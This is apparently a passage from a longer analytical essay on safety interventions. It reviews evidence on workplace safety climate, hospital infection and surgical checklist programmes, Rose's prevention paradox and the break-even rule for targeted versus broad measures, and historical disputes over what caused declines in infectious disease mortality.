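The two reviews disagree about whether injuries predict a group's safety climate better than climate predicts injuries. Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries are the better predictor, but the difference is small and the evidence for it is weak. They had only 11 samples for one direction and 10 for the other, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely.

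A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 58 per cent of groups with a better-than-average climate would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 42 per cent of the other groups. The link varied widely between studies and may be absent in some settings. It was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Staff's views of managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

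Measuring safety climate before injuries occur doesn't prove that a good climate prevents them. A crew on a dangerous site may have several injuries one year, say in a survey that managers neglect safety, and have several more the next year because the site is still dangerous. The survey would then predict injuries even though the climate didn't cause them. Some surveys make this worse by asking how hazardous the job is, which measures the danger of the work rather than the climate.

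Khadivar and colleagues (2025), using data from 70 countries, found fewer accidents at airlines whose chief executives had served longer. Experienced leaders may make an airline safer, but airlines may also replace their chief executives after a crash, which would produce the same pattern.

More surveys that measure safety climate and injuries at the same time will not show whether climate prevents injuries. That requires changing the climate at some workplaces and not at others. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a recent study of building workers in Ethiopia, measured both at a single point in time and acknowledges that it could not determine which affected the other. Researchers also have not agreed on what a climate survey should ask, according to *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia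 and colleagues, 2026).

### Infections in intensive care

Hospitals are better placed to run such tests, because infections and surgical complications are common enough to count. Their best-known programme began in Michigan in 2004. Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. The programme's organisers asked them to follow five procedures: wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter in the groin where possible, and remove catheters patients no longer needed.

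The list was only part of the programme. Hospitals put the supplies on one cart, each unit received its own infection rates, and staff took part in a wider programme on safety and teamwork. Nurses could also stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. This was much the same authority that the chemical plant operator was afraid to use to shut down a reaction.

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported that the average infection rate in 103 intensive-care units fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a drop of about 80 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how much rates would have fallen anyway.

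England copied the programme from 2009 to 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) followed 215 units, which joined in four groups at different times. In adult units the infection rate fell by 60 per cent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But infections did not fall any faster after staff were trained, and infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care fell in parallel. The researchers concluded that the drop was probably part of a general improvement in English hospitals.

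English hospitals had already heard about Michigan and were under pressure to reduce infections, so many units may have adopted the procedures before their training. The English result therefore doesn't show that the Michigan programme failed, but it does show how easily researchers using a simple before-and-after comparison could have credited the programme with the whole 60 per cent.

### The surgical checklist

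The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items target a single error, such as operating on the wrong patient or leaving a sponge inside. For others, team members introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

Researchers have tested it in three rather different ways:

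| Study | Design | Patients | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) | before and after, 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues (2014) | before and after, 101 hospitals in Ontario | about 109,000 and 106,000 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues (2015) | random order of introduction, 2 hospitals in Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |

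The first study made the checklist famous, but it had no comparison group, and hospital staff knew that researchers were watching. The Ontario study was far larger, and neither of the small changes it found was statistically significant. Its range of uncertainty for deaths ran from a 20 per cent fall in the odds to a 3 per cent rise. The checklist may therefore have brought a worthwhile benefit in Ontario, but the data rule out anything like the halving in the first study there.

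Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams did not really use it. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick the boxes without the team discussing them. Leape may well be right, but his explanation, like high-reliability theory, could be used to explain away any failure unless researchers also watch what teams do. Ontario hospitals also already had lower death rates, which left less room for improvement.

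The Norwegian trial has the best design of the three. The researchers introduced the checklist to surgical specialties one at a time, in random order, and compared operations with and without it. Complications fell by more than 40 per cent. Deaths also fell, but that could have been due to chance. The trial covered only five specialties at two hospitals, so it cannot show how the checklist would work elsewhere.

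### The list or the teamwork

People who favour targeted measures can point out that the Michigan procedures and many checklist items act directly on known causes of harm. Chlorhexidine, for example, kills bacteria on the skin regardless of how well nurses and doctors get along. On this view, the hospital programmes worked because they gave staff exact instructions, and the teamwork training was helpful but secondary.

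Others think the checklist accounted for the smaller part of the programme's success. In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost himself, argued that the programme succeeded partly because hospitals joined a network, felt pressure from their peers and came to see infections as a problem they could solve. Doctors had long known about hand-washing, but under the programme somebody would stop them if they forgot.

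Some evidence for the second view comes from surgery. At the eight hospitals in the first checklist study, complications fell most where staff attitudes to teamwork and safety improved most, with a correlation of about 0.71. But with only eight hospitals, the true correlation could be almost anything above zero.

In a study of American veterans' hospitals by Neily and colleagues (2010), surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent at 74 hospitals that had received team training and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet received it. The study was not randomised. The training also included briefings guided by checklists, so the study did not test team training without checklists.

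Efforts to encourage staff to speak up have had mixed results. In a review of 14 healthcare studies, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) found that education alone often failed to change behaviour, while video messages of support from senior staff improved it. This fits what happened in Michigan, where nurses had explicit permission to intervene and a specific list to point to. Nurses need less courage to point out that a doctor has skipped a listed step than to say that something feels wrong.

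Each part probably made the other more useful, because the procedures gave nurses something definite to enforce and the nurses' authority made doctors more likely to follow the procedures. This is a judgement, since no study described here tested the parts separately.

### A decisive trial

The evidence differs a good deal between types of programme:

| Programme | Best test so far | Evidence that it reduces harm |
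|---|---|---|
| Regular feedback to supervisors | small controlled studies | good for safer habits, thin for injuries |
| Short courses | controlled studies | weak |
| Observation by colleagues, with repairs | one railroad unit and its neighbours | suggestive |
| Catheter procedures with teamwork | staggered introduction in England | large falls, cause uncertain |
| Surgical checklist | random order at two hospitals | promising but inconsistent |
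| Surgical team training | comparison without random assignment | fairly promising |

None of these studies counted disasters. A trial could not realistically do so either, but it could show whether a culture programme reduces smaller accidents and whether it adds any benefit to a list of specific precautions. Researchers would assign sites at random to four groups: one would get the list, one the culture programme, one both, and one would carry on as before. Random assignment would also avoid the problem Leveson complains about, in which researchers pick out organisations with few accidents and then credit their practices for the low numbers.

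The number of sites matters more than the number of incidents at each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rail yards average 10 incidents a year, that a programme cuts this to 8, and that yards differ in their true rates by a standard deviation of a quarter of the average. The variance of one yard's count is then its chance variation plus the square of that spread:

without the programme, 10 + 2.5² = 16.25; with it, 8 + 2² = 12.

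The expected difference of 2 must again be about 2.8 standard errors, so each group needs

(16.25 + 12) × 2.8² ÷ 2² ≈ 55 yards.

If the programme halved incidents, the same calculation would give only about 7 yards in each group, though researchers would want a few more because the approximation is poor for such small numbers. A railroad could therefore test a claim as large as the San Antonio one fairly cheaply. Detecting a 20 per cent fall would require yards from across the whole industry. It would take even more yards to find out whether the list and the culture programme work better together than one would expect from their separate effects.

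The trial should last at least two years, since the gain among nursing-home staff had faded after one year. Outsiders who do not know which group a site belongs to should count the incidents, and observers should record whether people at each site carry out the programme. Before they see any results, the researchers should publish their method of analysis, including how they will handle a month like April 2007.

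## When to protect those at high risk and when to lower everyone's risk

If a trial showed that a safety programme works, a railroad would still have to choose where to use it. It could give a lot of help to the yards with the most incidents, or a little to every yard. Epidemiologists have argued over a similar choice, mostly about heart disease, since Geoffrey Rose's 1985 paper. Rose compared the high-risk strategy of protecting the people most likely to fall ill with the population strategy of modestly lowering everyone's risk.

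Both population and high-risk strategies can use targeted or broad measures. For example, a law requiring the valve at every plant is a population strategy that uses a targeted measure, while a culture programme at the worst plant is a high-risk strategy that uses a broad measure.

### Rose's two strategies

Rose distinguished why some people in a population have high blood pressure from why some populations have much more of it than others, two questions that doctors tend to treat as one. He compared middle-aged Kenyan nomads with London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much in one group as in the other, probably for much the same reasons, mainly genetic. But the whole London distribution was higher, so high blood pressure was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads.

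Under the high-risk strategy, doctors screen people for differences in individual risk and treat those in most danger. Rose saw several advantages in this. The advice suits the person who gets it, since a smoker with a cough has a special reason to stop, and the doctor feels justified in raising the subject. In one trial, Rose's team screened about 20,000 civil servants, identified some 1,500 smokers at especially high risk and counselled a random half of them. He called the results excellent and thought the men responded because they knew they had a special reason to stop. The strategy also directs scarce staff time to the people it helps most. Because people at high risk stand to benefit most from treatment, the benefit is more likely to outweigh any side effects.

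The first drawback of the high-risk strategy is that it depends on screening. Arteries start to clog early in life, so doctors might have to test cholesterol from about the age of ten, and repeat the test because levels change. The people who come to be screened are often those at least risk. Rose also called the strategy palliative, because it leaves the causes of disease in place and every generation will contain new people who are susceptible to them. Patients also have to behave differently from their friends. If a man's workplace encourages heavy drinking, a doctor's warning about his liver is unlikely to make him stop.

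Heart attacks were also hard to predict. In a British heart disease project, 2 per cent of the men had signs of poor blood supply to the heart as well as other risk factors. Over five years, 22 per cent of this group had a heart attack, compared with 4 per cent of all the men. Yet most of them had none, and 88 per cent of the attacks happened to men outside the group.

Rose's clearest example of the same problem was Down's syndrome, which is much more likely when the mother is older:

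| Mother's age | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of Down's syndrome births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but accounted for half the cases, because there were so many of them. A programme for mothers over 40 could reach at most 13 per cent of cases.

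The population strategy tries to shift the whole distribution of risk. Using data from a long-running study in Framingham, Massachusetts, Rose estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to about a 30 per cent fall in deaths attributable to blood pressure. He also expected the gains to sustain themselves, because people need less persuasion once not smoking is normal and food companies have adapted to healthier diets.

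### The prevention paradox

The main weakness of the population strategy is what Rose called the *prevention paradox*: a measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it, so they have little reason to make the effort. Rose noted that many doctors who had taken up anti-smoking education with enthusiasm lost heart because they succeeded with only 5 or 10 per cent of patients.

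When each person gains so little, even a small risk of harm can also outweigh the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose therefore wanted anyone adding something new, such as a drug, to produce adequate evidence that it is safe, but he was willing to presume that removing an abnormal exposure, such as cigarette smoke, is safe.

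Rose did not think that health services usually had to choose between the strategies, and he expected many diseases to need both for a long time. His priority was still to find and control the causes that make a disease common. He saw protecting susceptible people as an interim measure until those causes were known and could be controlled. But a health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between the two strategies.

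### The break-even rule

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900,000 people in a population of a million each have a 1 per cent risk of a disease, and the other 100,000 have a 5 per cent risk. The first group will have 9,000 cases and the second 5,000. Halving the high-risk group's risk prevents 2,500 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by 20 per cent prevents slightly more, 2,800. If the high-risk group's risk is 15 per cent instead, halving it prevents 7,500 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by 20 per cent prevents only 4,800.

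A general rule follows. Let *N* be the total number of cases and *S* the share of them that come from the high-risk group. If the targeted measure cuts that group's risk by a fraction *T*, it prevents *S* × *T* × *N* cases. If the broad measure cuts everyone's risk by a fraction *B*, it prevents *B* × *N*. Targeting therefore prevents more cases when

*S* > *B* ÷ *T*.

In the example, *B* ÷ *T* is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 per cent, and the two strategies break even when the high-risk group's risk is 6 per cent:

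| Risk in the high-risk group | Its share of all cases | Prevented by targeting | Prevented by the broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 2,500 | 2,800 |
| 6% | 40% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 15% | 63% | 7,500 | 4,800 |

The high-risk group's share of cases matters more than its members' level of risk. Mothers aged 45 and over were about 50 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but they accounted for only 2 per cent of such births. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of ways to reduce smoking, states that the best strategy depends on the disease, on how its risk factors are distributed and on whether the hoped-for reduction is achievable.

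The rule assumes that both measures cost the same. To compare cases prevented per pound, the threshold must be multiplied by the cost of targeting and divided by the cost of the broad measure. If targeting costs half as much, the threshold in the example falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and targeting prevents more cases per pound even in the first row. A health service that can afford both measures would prevent about 4,800 of the 14,000 cases in that row, assuming that each works as well in combination as it does alone. This is 500 fewer than the sum of their separate effects, because either measure alone would have protected some of the same people.

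The same rule also applies to hazards. In the invented plant described earlier, a valve cut the risk of a gas leak by 80 per cent and a change in management cut every risk by 5 per cent. The threshold is 5 ÷ 80, or about 6 per cent. The valve therefore reduced total risk more than the management change did when gas leaks made up 40 per cent of the plant's risk, but not when they made up 5 per cent.

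### Better prediction of who is at risk

Doctors in Rose's day often treated people because a single measurement, such as cholesterol, was high. They can now combine age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other facts into one estimate of risk, which raises *S*, and they have better drugs, which raise *T*. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, tested what difference this makes, using a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults. They estimated how many deaths from heart disease three strategies would prevent in Canada over ten years:

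| Strategy | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | 5,160 |
| Give statins to everyone with high cholesterol | 15,500 |
| Give statins to everyone at high overall risk | 35,800 |

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. The third strategy treats only slightly more people than the second, 12.9 per cent of the population compared with 11.1 per cent, but targets treatment much better. Two-thirds of the people it treats do not have high cholesterol. Over half of Canadians had less than a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying of heart disease within ten years, so lowering their risk further could save few lives.

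These figures assume that everyone takes the drugs, but Manuel and colleagues calculated that the third strategy would still match the population strategy if only 16 per cent did. The comparison also depends on how much a population strategy can achieve. Jackson, Lynch and Harper pointed out in *Preventing coronary heart disease* (2006) that the Canadian estimate assumed a population strategy would cut deaths by only 2.7 per cent. If deaths prevented rose in proportion to the fall in cholesterol, everyone's cholesterol would have to drop by about 14 per cent to match the drugs at full use. Manuel and colleagues thought even 10 per cent was optimistic, because neither community programmes nor large industrial populations had achieved it.

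In practice, patients can be lost at every stage of a high-risk strategy. Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, cite Scottish research in which about half the people with high blood pressure did not know they had it. Almost half of those diagnosed received no treatment, and about half of those treated still had high blood pressure. That leaves roughly one in eight with their blood pressure under control. If control halved the risk of a heart attack (an invented figure), the average risk among everyone with high blood pressure would fall by only about 6 per cent. The rule should use this value for *T*, and a measure that cut everyone's risk by 20 per cent would then always be better.

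Ahmadi and Lanphear also pooled 22 studies of why deaths from heart disease fell, mostly in richer countries. They attributed 48 per cent of the fall to lower risk factors across the population and 42 per cent to medical care. They take this as support for Rose, but the gap is small and the results varied widely, with the share attributed to risk factors ranging from 19 per cent in Barbados to 73 per cent in Iceland. All 22 studies used the same mathematical model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different methods.

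A fall in smoking or cholesterol also doesn't show that a public health campaign caused it, because drugs could account for some of the fall. But *Decline in Coronary Mortality in Sweden between 1986 and 2002* estimates that changes in three risk factors prevented about 6,705 deaths in 2002 among people without diagnosed heart disease, and that drugs accounted for only 775 of them.

The balance may change as treatment improves. In the studies that Ahmadi and Lanphear collected, reductions in risk factors accounted for 53 per cent of the fall in England and Wales between 1981 and 2000, and medical care for 38 per cent. Between 2000 and 2007, risk factors accounted for 34 per cent and medical care for 52 per cent. This fits Manuel and colleagues' argument that Rose's comparison needed updating, although it doesn't show that Rose was wrong about the medicine of the 1980s.

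### Effects on inequality

Frohlich and Potvin (2008), in *The Inequality Paradox*, argued that measures offered to everyone can widen differences in health, because some people are better able than others to use what is offered to improve their health. Someone with money and time can act on advice about diet more easily than someone with neither. Frohlich and Potvin wanted additional help for vulnerable groups, meaning people whose social circumstances expose them to many risks at once.

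This could happen in the invented population of a million. Suppose a campaign cuts the risk of the 900,000 people at lower risk by 25 per cent, but that of the 100,000 at high risk by only 5 per cent. It would prevent 2,500 cases, as many as the targeted measure of halving the high-risk group's risk. But the high-risk group, which started with five times the risk of everyone else, would end with 6.3 times under the campaign and 2.5 times under the targeted measure.

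One reply is that the effect on inequality depends on the kind of population measure. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* gives examples of laws that work without persuading people one by one, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats, which benefits poor families even if they never read health advice. Targeted programmes can also widen inequality because screening, as Rose noticed, tends to attract the people who need it least.

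Michael Marmot, another epidemiologist, proposed a compromise called *proportionate universalism*, in which everyone gets some help and disadvantaged people get more. This may not be enough if groups respond differently to the same help. In *Empirical design of population health strategies*, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) compared how much fruit and vegetables Japanese men ate, depending on whether they had university degrees or had not studied beyond high school. Differences in resources such as income and social support explained at most 40 per cent of the gap. The rest came from differences in how those resources were related to diet, and from factors they had not measured. They concluded that giving the less educated men more income might not close the gap, though a survey taken at one time cannot show what extra income would do.

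### Fairness to people who gain little

In the invented population, halving a high-risk person's risk lowers it by 2.5 percentage points, so treating 40 such people prevents one case. Cutting an ordinary person's risk by 20 per cent lowers it by 0.2 points, so 500 such people must take part to prevent one case. Ethicists ask whether it is fair to spend money on such small reductions while others are in serious danger, and whether it is fair to burden 500 people to prevent one case.

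People find it hard to choose between protecting those at high risk and lowering everyone's risk, even when they know the arithmetic. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls an epidemiologist who praised population strategies in a talk and then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving at just over 80 instead of going after reckless young drivers. John thinks such reactions come from a real conflict between helping those at greatest risk and doing the most good overall.

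*Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Tony Hope in which volunteers set out to rescue a trapped miner. Each rescuer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying if 100 go, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if 100,000 go. Every rescuer therefore prefers the larger party, but about ten of them will die to save one man. Hope concludes that a health service makes the same mistake if it ignores small risks to many people to pay for a rescue. Kelleher objects that the rescuers take on a new risk, while a health service that pays for treatment only leaves an existing risk in place.

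Norman Daniels, another philosopher, thinks concentrated risk deserves some priority. He imagines five tablets that could either save Alice, who will otherwise die, or protect five people who each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying. Daniels would save Alice, although he thinks this preference may be strong enough only to break ties. Kelleher tests the idea with two automatic firing squads. One will shoot the only prisoner in front of it, and the other will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners at random. He sees no reason to stop the first rather than the second. He admits he is relying on intuition, but adds that the rival theories he considers also support prevention when it saves more lives.

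Thompson (2016) points out in *Rose's Prevention Paradox* that the burdens and benefits of a measure applied to a whole population fall on the same people. If a typical person would give up more than they can expect to gain, a government can be justified in not adopting the measure. This argument is strongest where people mainly endanger themselves, as with diet. It is much weaker for a chemical plant, because the owner bears most of the cost of a safety valve while the neighbours get much of the benefit.

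### From patients to plants

Some researchers have applied Rose's reasoning outside medicine. *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, a glossary for disaster planners, suggests that the prevention paradox can help them understand and reduce risk. It says that risk usually follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle. Industrial risk may not follow that curve, so regulators have to find out how it is distributed before they can use the break-even rule.

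Some accident risks are spread widely. Ordinary train drivers very occasionally miss a red signal, and well-trained flight crews have flown into mountains. In such cases it makes sense to fit a safety device to every train or aircraft, because nobody can tell in advance which few drivers or crews will need it.

Other risks may be concentrated. In Reason's figures for 1995, the worst airlines were 42 times as dangerous for passengers as the best. Suppose that some airlines were as dangerous as the worst and all others as safe as the best. The dangerous ones would account for about 30 per cent of the risk if they carried 1 per cent of passengers, and 69 per cent if they carried 5 per cent. If regulators could either halve the risk on the dangerous airlines or cut everyone's by 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, they should concentrate on the dangerous airlines once these carry more than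 about 1.6 per cent of passengers.

Dangerous organisations are harder to identify than patients at high risk of heart disease, because there are so few accidents to learn from. In the earlier illustration of layered defences, the badly run half of organisations accounted for 96 per cent of the cases in which all three layers failed. If inspectors could tell the badly run from the well run only 70 per cent of the time, the half they labelled badly run would account for about 69 per cent of these cases. Targeting would still usually be worthwhile, but only if it changed the organisations it reached. *The High-benefit Approach*, a paper on precision medicine, warns that the patients at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment. Badly run plants may likewise be the least able to carry out a safety programme.

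The prevention paradox also affects managers. Suppose, as before, that a programme halves a rate of one serious accident per 1,000 plant-years. A manager who adopts the programme and runs a plant for 20 years has about a 1 per cent chance of preventing an accident there. Across 246 plants, the same programme prevents about one accident every eight years. Each manager may reasonably see little to gain, which is a reason for the industry or its regulator to decide for all of them.

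### When one accident harms everyone

Rose's patients fell ill one at a time, but a single accident can kill many people at once. Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year (again an invented figure). If their risks are independent, about 100 will die, and a measure that halves the risk will save about 50 people a year. If one accident would kill all of them, the expected number of deaths is still 100, but in 9,999 years out of 10,000 nobody dies. Halving the risk saves as many people on average, but almost nobody would ever see the benefit.

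This changes the ethical argument. In Hope's example, about ten rescuers would almost certainly die, and in Kelleher's, one of 1,000 prisoners certainly would. But a single accident that threatens everyone will probably never happen, so paying to prevent it may mean letting a patient die when the accident would have killed nobody anyway. However, an average number of deaths doesn't account for the loss of a whole community, or of humanity's future if the accident causes extinction.

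When an accident at any one site would be enough to harm everyone, the important figure is the chance of at least one accident. If that chance is small, it is close to the sum of the risks at all the sites, and the break-even rule still works. If it is large, even a good measure may leave too much risk. Suppose that over ten years 90 sites each have a 1 per cent chance of such an accident and ten others each have a 10 per cent chance:

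| Measure | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Cut the risk at every site by 20% | 79% |
| Halve the risk at the ten worst sites | 76% |
| Close the ten worst sites | 60% |

As the rule implies, halving the risk at the ten worst sites is better than cutting it by 20 per cent everywhere, but the difference hardly matters. Even if those ten were closed, the other 90 would together be very dangerous, though each is fairly safe. This technology would be acceptable only with a far larger reduction in risk at every site, or with far fewer sites.

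The sites may also share a cause of failure, such as a flaw in a valve that all of them use. Suppose ten sites each have a 1 per cent chance of an accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.6 per cent, while the chance of all ten is practically zero. If a single flaw causes every accident, both chances are 1 per cent. A shared cause is therefore less dangerous if one accident would cause a disaster, provided each site's own risk stays the same. It is much more dangerous if a region could cope with one accident but not with ten at once.

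In that second case, making the worst site safer would do little good, and engineers would have to correct the flaw at every site. Rose's caution about adding something new to a whole population also applies, because a regulator who requires the same valve everywhere may create a shared flaw. Allowing several designs reduces this danger, but gives inspectors more kinds of valve to understand and test.

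## What the history of disease control shows about each approach

Both sides of the argument about technology cite the history of disease control, but historians and economists who re-examined the records found that they support each side less firmly than popular accounts suggest. Advocates of broad measures point to diseases that faded as people became richer and better fed, while advocates of targeted measures point to smallpox, which a vaccine wiped out.

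### McKeown and the decline of infectious disease

Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine in Birmingham, examined the causes of death one at a time to find out why death rates in England and Wales had fallen so far since the mid-nineteenth century. Deaths from tuberculosis, one of the biggest causes, had been falling for about a century before streptomycin, the first effective drug, was introduced in 1947. McKeown calculated that the drug accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total fall in tuberculosis deaths.

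He then ruled out other explanations. Medicine had come too late, and clean water could do little about airborne diseases, which accounted for much of the decline. He also doubted that most of the germs had become milder. That left greater resistance to infection, which he attributed mainly to better food.

Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, attributes the lasting interest in McKeown's work to its underlying question of whether targeted interventions or a broad redistribution of resources would do more for public health. Grundy (2005), in *The McKeown debate*, notes that the work appeared on many student reading lists for decades. In Canada, according to *The bio-psycho-social determinants of health*, McKeown and a 1974 government report helped persuade a group of researchers to leave medical care off their list of the main influences on health.

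An argument by elimination fails if it wrongly rejects a cause or leaves one off the list. Szreter (2002), in *Rethinking McKeown*, objects that McKeown neglected politics, since economic growth does not produce sewers unless town councils vote to pay for them. The economist Angus Deaton also objects that English aristocrats ate far better than labourers, yet until about 1750 they lived no longer. Colgrove (2002) describes McKeown's conclusions as largely discredited.

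Link and Phelan (2002), in *McKeown and the Idea That Social Conditions Are Fundamental Causes of Disease*, replied in defence of McKeown's wider idea that social conditions affect health. They argued that people with money, knowledge and useful connections can avoid whatever is dangerous at the time, so they stay healthier even as the diseases change. McKeown's wider idea could therefore be right even if he was wrong about food.

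His doubts about specific measures have also held up better than his explanation. American deaths from tuberculosis fell from 194 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 71 in 1930, before there was an effective drug. Campaigners had opened hospitals to isolate patients, banned spitting in public and made doctors report cases. The economists Anderson, Charles and Rees and a colleague studied these measures in more than 500 towns and cities. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* reports that opening a state hospital cut deaths by almost 4 per cent and compulsory reporting had a modest effect, but the campaign as a whole contributed little to the decline. Better food could explain the decline, but so could better housing, a milder germ or growing immunity.

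### National wealth and child survival

Writers on AI safety who favour broad measures point out that children are much less likely to die in richer countries, even though nobody can identify a particular child whom economic growth saved. The pattern is strong, but money protects children indirectly, by paying for food, vaccines, clean water and schools. A poor country can sometimes get these without becoming rich first.

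In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. People in richer countries lived longer, but the curve had also moved upwards during the twentieth century, so a country at a given income had a longer life expectancy than an equally rich country decades earlier (Lutz and Kebede 2018, *Education and Health*). Preston attributed this shift to medical progress and health care. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Lutz and Kebede doubt that income is the main driver even of the part Preston credited to it, and argue that education is.

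If Lutz and Kebede are right, the case for broad measures is only slightly weaker, because education is also a broad measure. But advocates could no longer simply infer that wealth improves survival. Healthier people also earn more, so some of the correlation between wealth and survival must reflect the effect of health on income.

### Who can claim clean water?

Supporters of both targeted and broad measures cite clean water as an example. An engineer sees a sand filter at the waterworks as a device that removes germs, while someone who favours broad measures sees it as a change to the surroundings in which a whole city lives. Both are partly right. The filter stops only the germs that people would have drunk, but these germs cause several diseases, and nobody has to remember to use it. Piped water is a broader measure, because a family with plenty of it can also wash hands, clothes and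 dishes.

The benefit of sanitary investment has been difficult to measure. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) describes how researchers using broadly the same English records reached very different answers. Chapman credited town spending with up to 60 per cent of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900. Harris and Hinde found no obvious connection, because deaths fell in both towns and countryside, regardless of how much the local council had spent.

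American cities seemed to offer a clearer test because they began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years. Researchers could compare a city that had just started treating its water with others that had not. In 2005, David Cutler and Grant Miller made this comparison for 13 cities between 1900 and 1936. They concluded that clean water explained 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality and 74 per cent of the fall in infant mortality. Many scholars cited the second figure.

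Cutler and Miller had mixed two ways of expressing a percentage change, and correcting this lowered both figures, to 41 and 59 per cent. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, then reported that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong. With the right counts, the estimated reduction in infant mortality from filtration fell from 35 per cent to 12 per cent. Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, accepted the correction but still attributed 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality to clean water.

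Much of the remaining dispute is about how many people lived in each city. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population, which officials counted only every ten years. For 1910 to 1917 the Census Bureau assumed that each city was growing as it had in the previous decade, but Detroit was growing much faster. The official method gave it slightly over 600,000 people in 1917, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives over 800,000. Detroit's death rate that year was therefore 1,894 per 100,000 by the official method and 1,405 by the straight line. Cutler and Miller used the official rates for the years they covered and the straight line afterwards. Anderson and colleagues used the straight line throughout.

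| Estimated effect of filtration | Infant deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 13 cities, as first published in 2005 | −35% | −15% |
| 13 cities, errors corrected | −12% | −12% |
| 13 cities, one method for population | −12% | −8% |
| 25 cities, re-examination | −11 to −12% | −1 to −2% (could be chance) |

The two teams also disagree about dates. For example, Philadelphia opened its filter plants in stages between 1902 and 1909, so the date when the city began filtering its water is a matter of judgment. Cutler and Miller re-ran their analysis with all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates, and every result fell within their original range of uncertainty. This suggests that the choice of dates matters little to their findings, but the question of population remains open.

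*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022), the final version of the re-examination, covers 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. Filtration was the only measure the economists studied that seems to have contributed to the fall in deaths. The others included chlorination, sewage treatment and standards for milk. In their earlier reply, they estimated that filtration accounted for 8 to 14 per cent of the decline in total mortality in the original 13 cities, after all their changes were applied.

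The lower estimates seem more credible, because the official population figures were plainly wrong for fast-growing cities and a change of method halfway through can be mistaken for a real effect. Both teams still found that filtration reduced infant deaths, with best estimates close to 12 per cent. Infant mortality in the 13 cities fell by 62 per cent over the period, so filtration explains perhaps a fifth of that at most. The causes of the rest remain poorly understood.

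### Several routes to one disease

Even a perfect water filter may save few lives if the germs also spread in other ways. Aidt and colleagues cite research which found that about 83 per cent of classical cholera outbreaks and 74 per cent of typhoid outbreaks came through water, compared with 11 per cent for campylobacter, a common cause of diarrhoea. Much of the rest spread through flies, dirty hands and spoiled food. This would explain why studies repeatedly found that filtration cut typhoid deaths sharply but had smaller effects on other deaths. In American cities, according to NBER, filtration reduced young children's deaths from diarrhoea by 15 per cent outside the summer but had little effect between June and September, when most of these deaths occurred.

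Suppose, using invented numbers, that dirty water and filth in the streets would each, alone, infect 90 per cent of a town's children in a year. If the two act independently, together they infect 99 per cent. Cleaning the water or building sewers alone lowers this only to 90 per cent, but doing both prevents nearly all the infections. Researchers who studied only one of the measures would therefore think it almost useless if it came first and highly effective if it came second.

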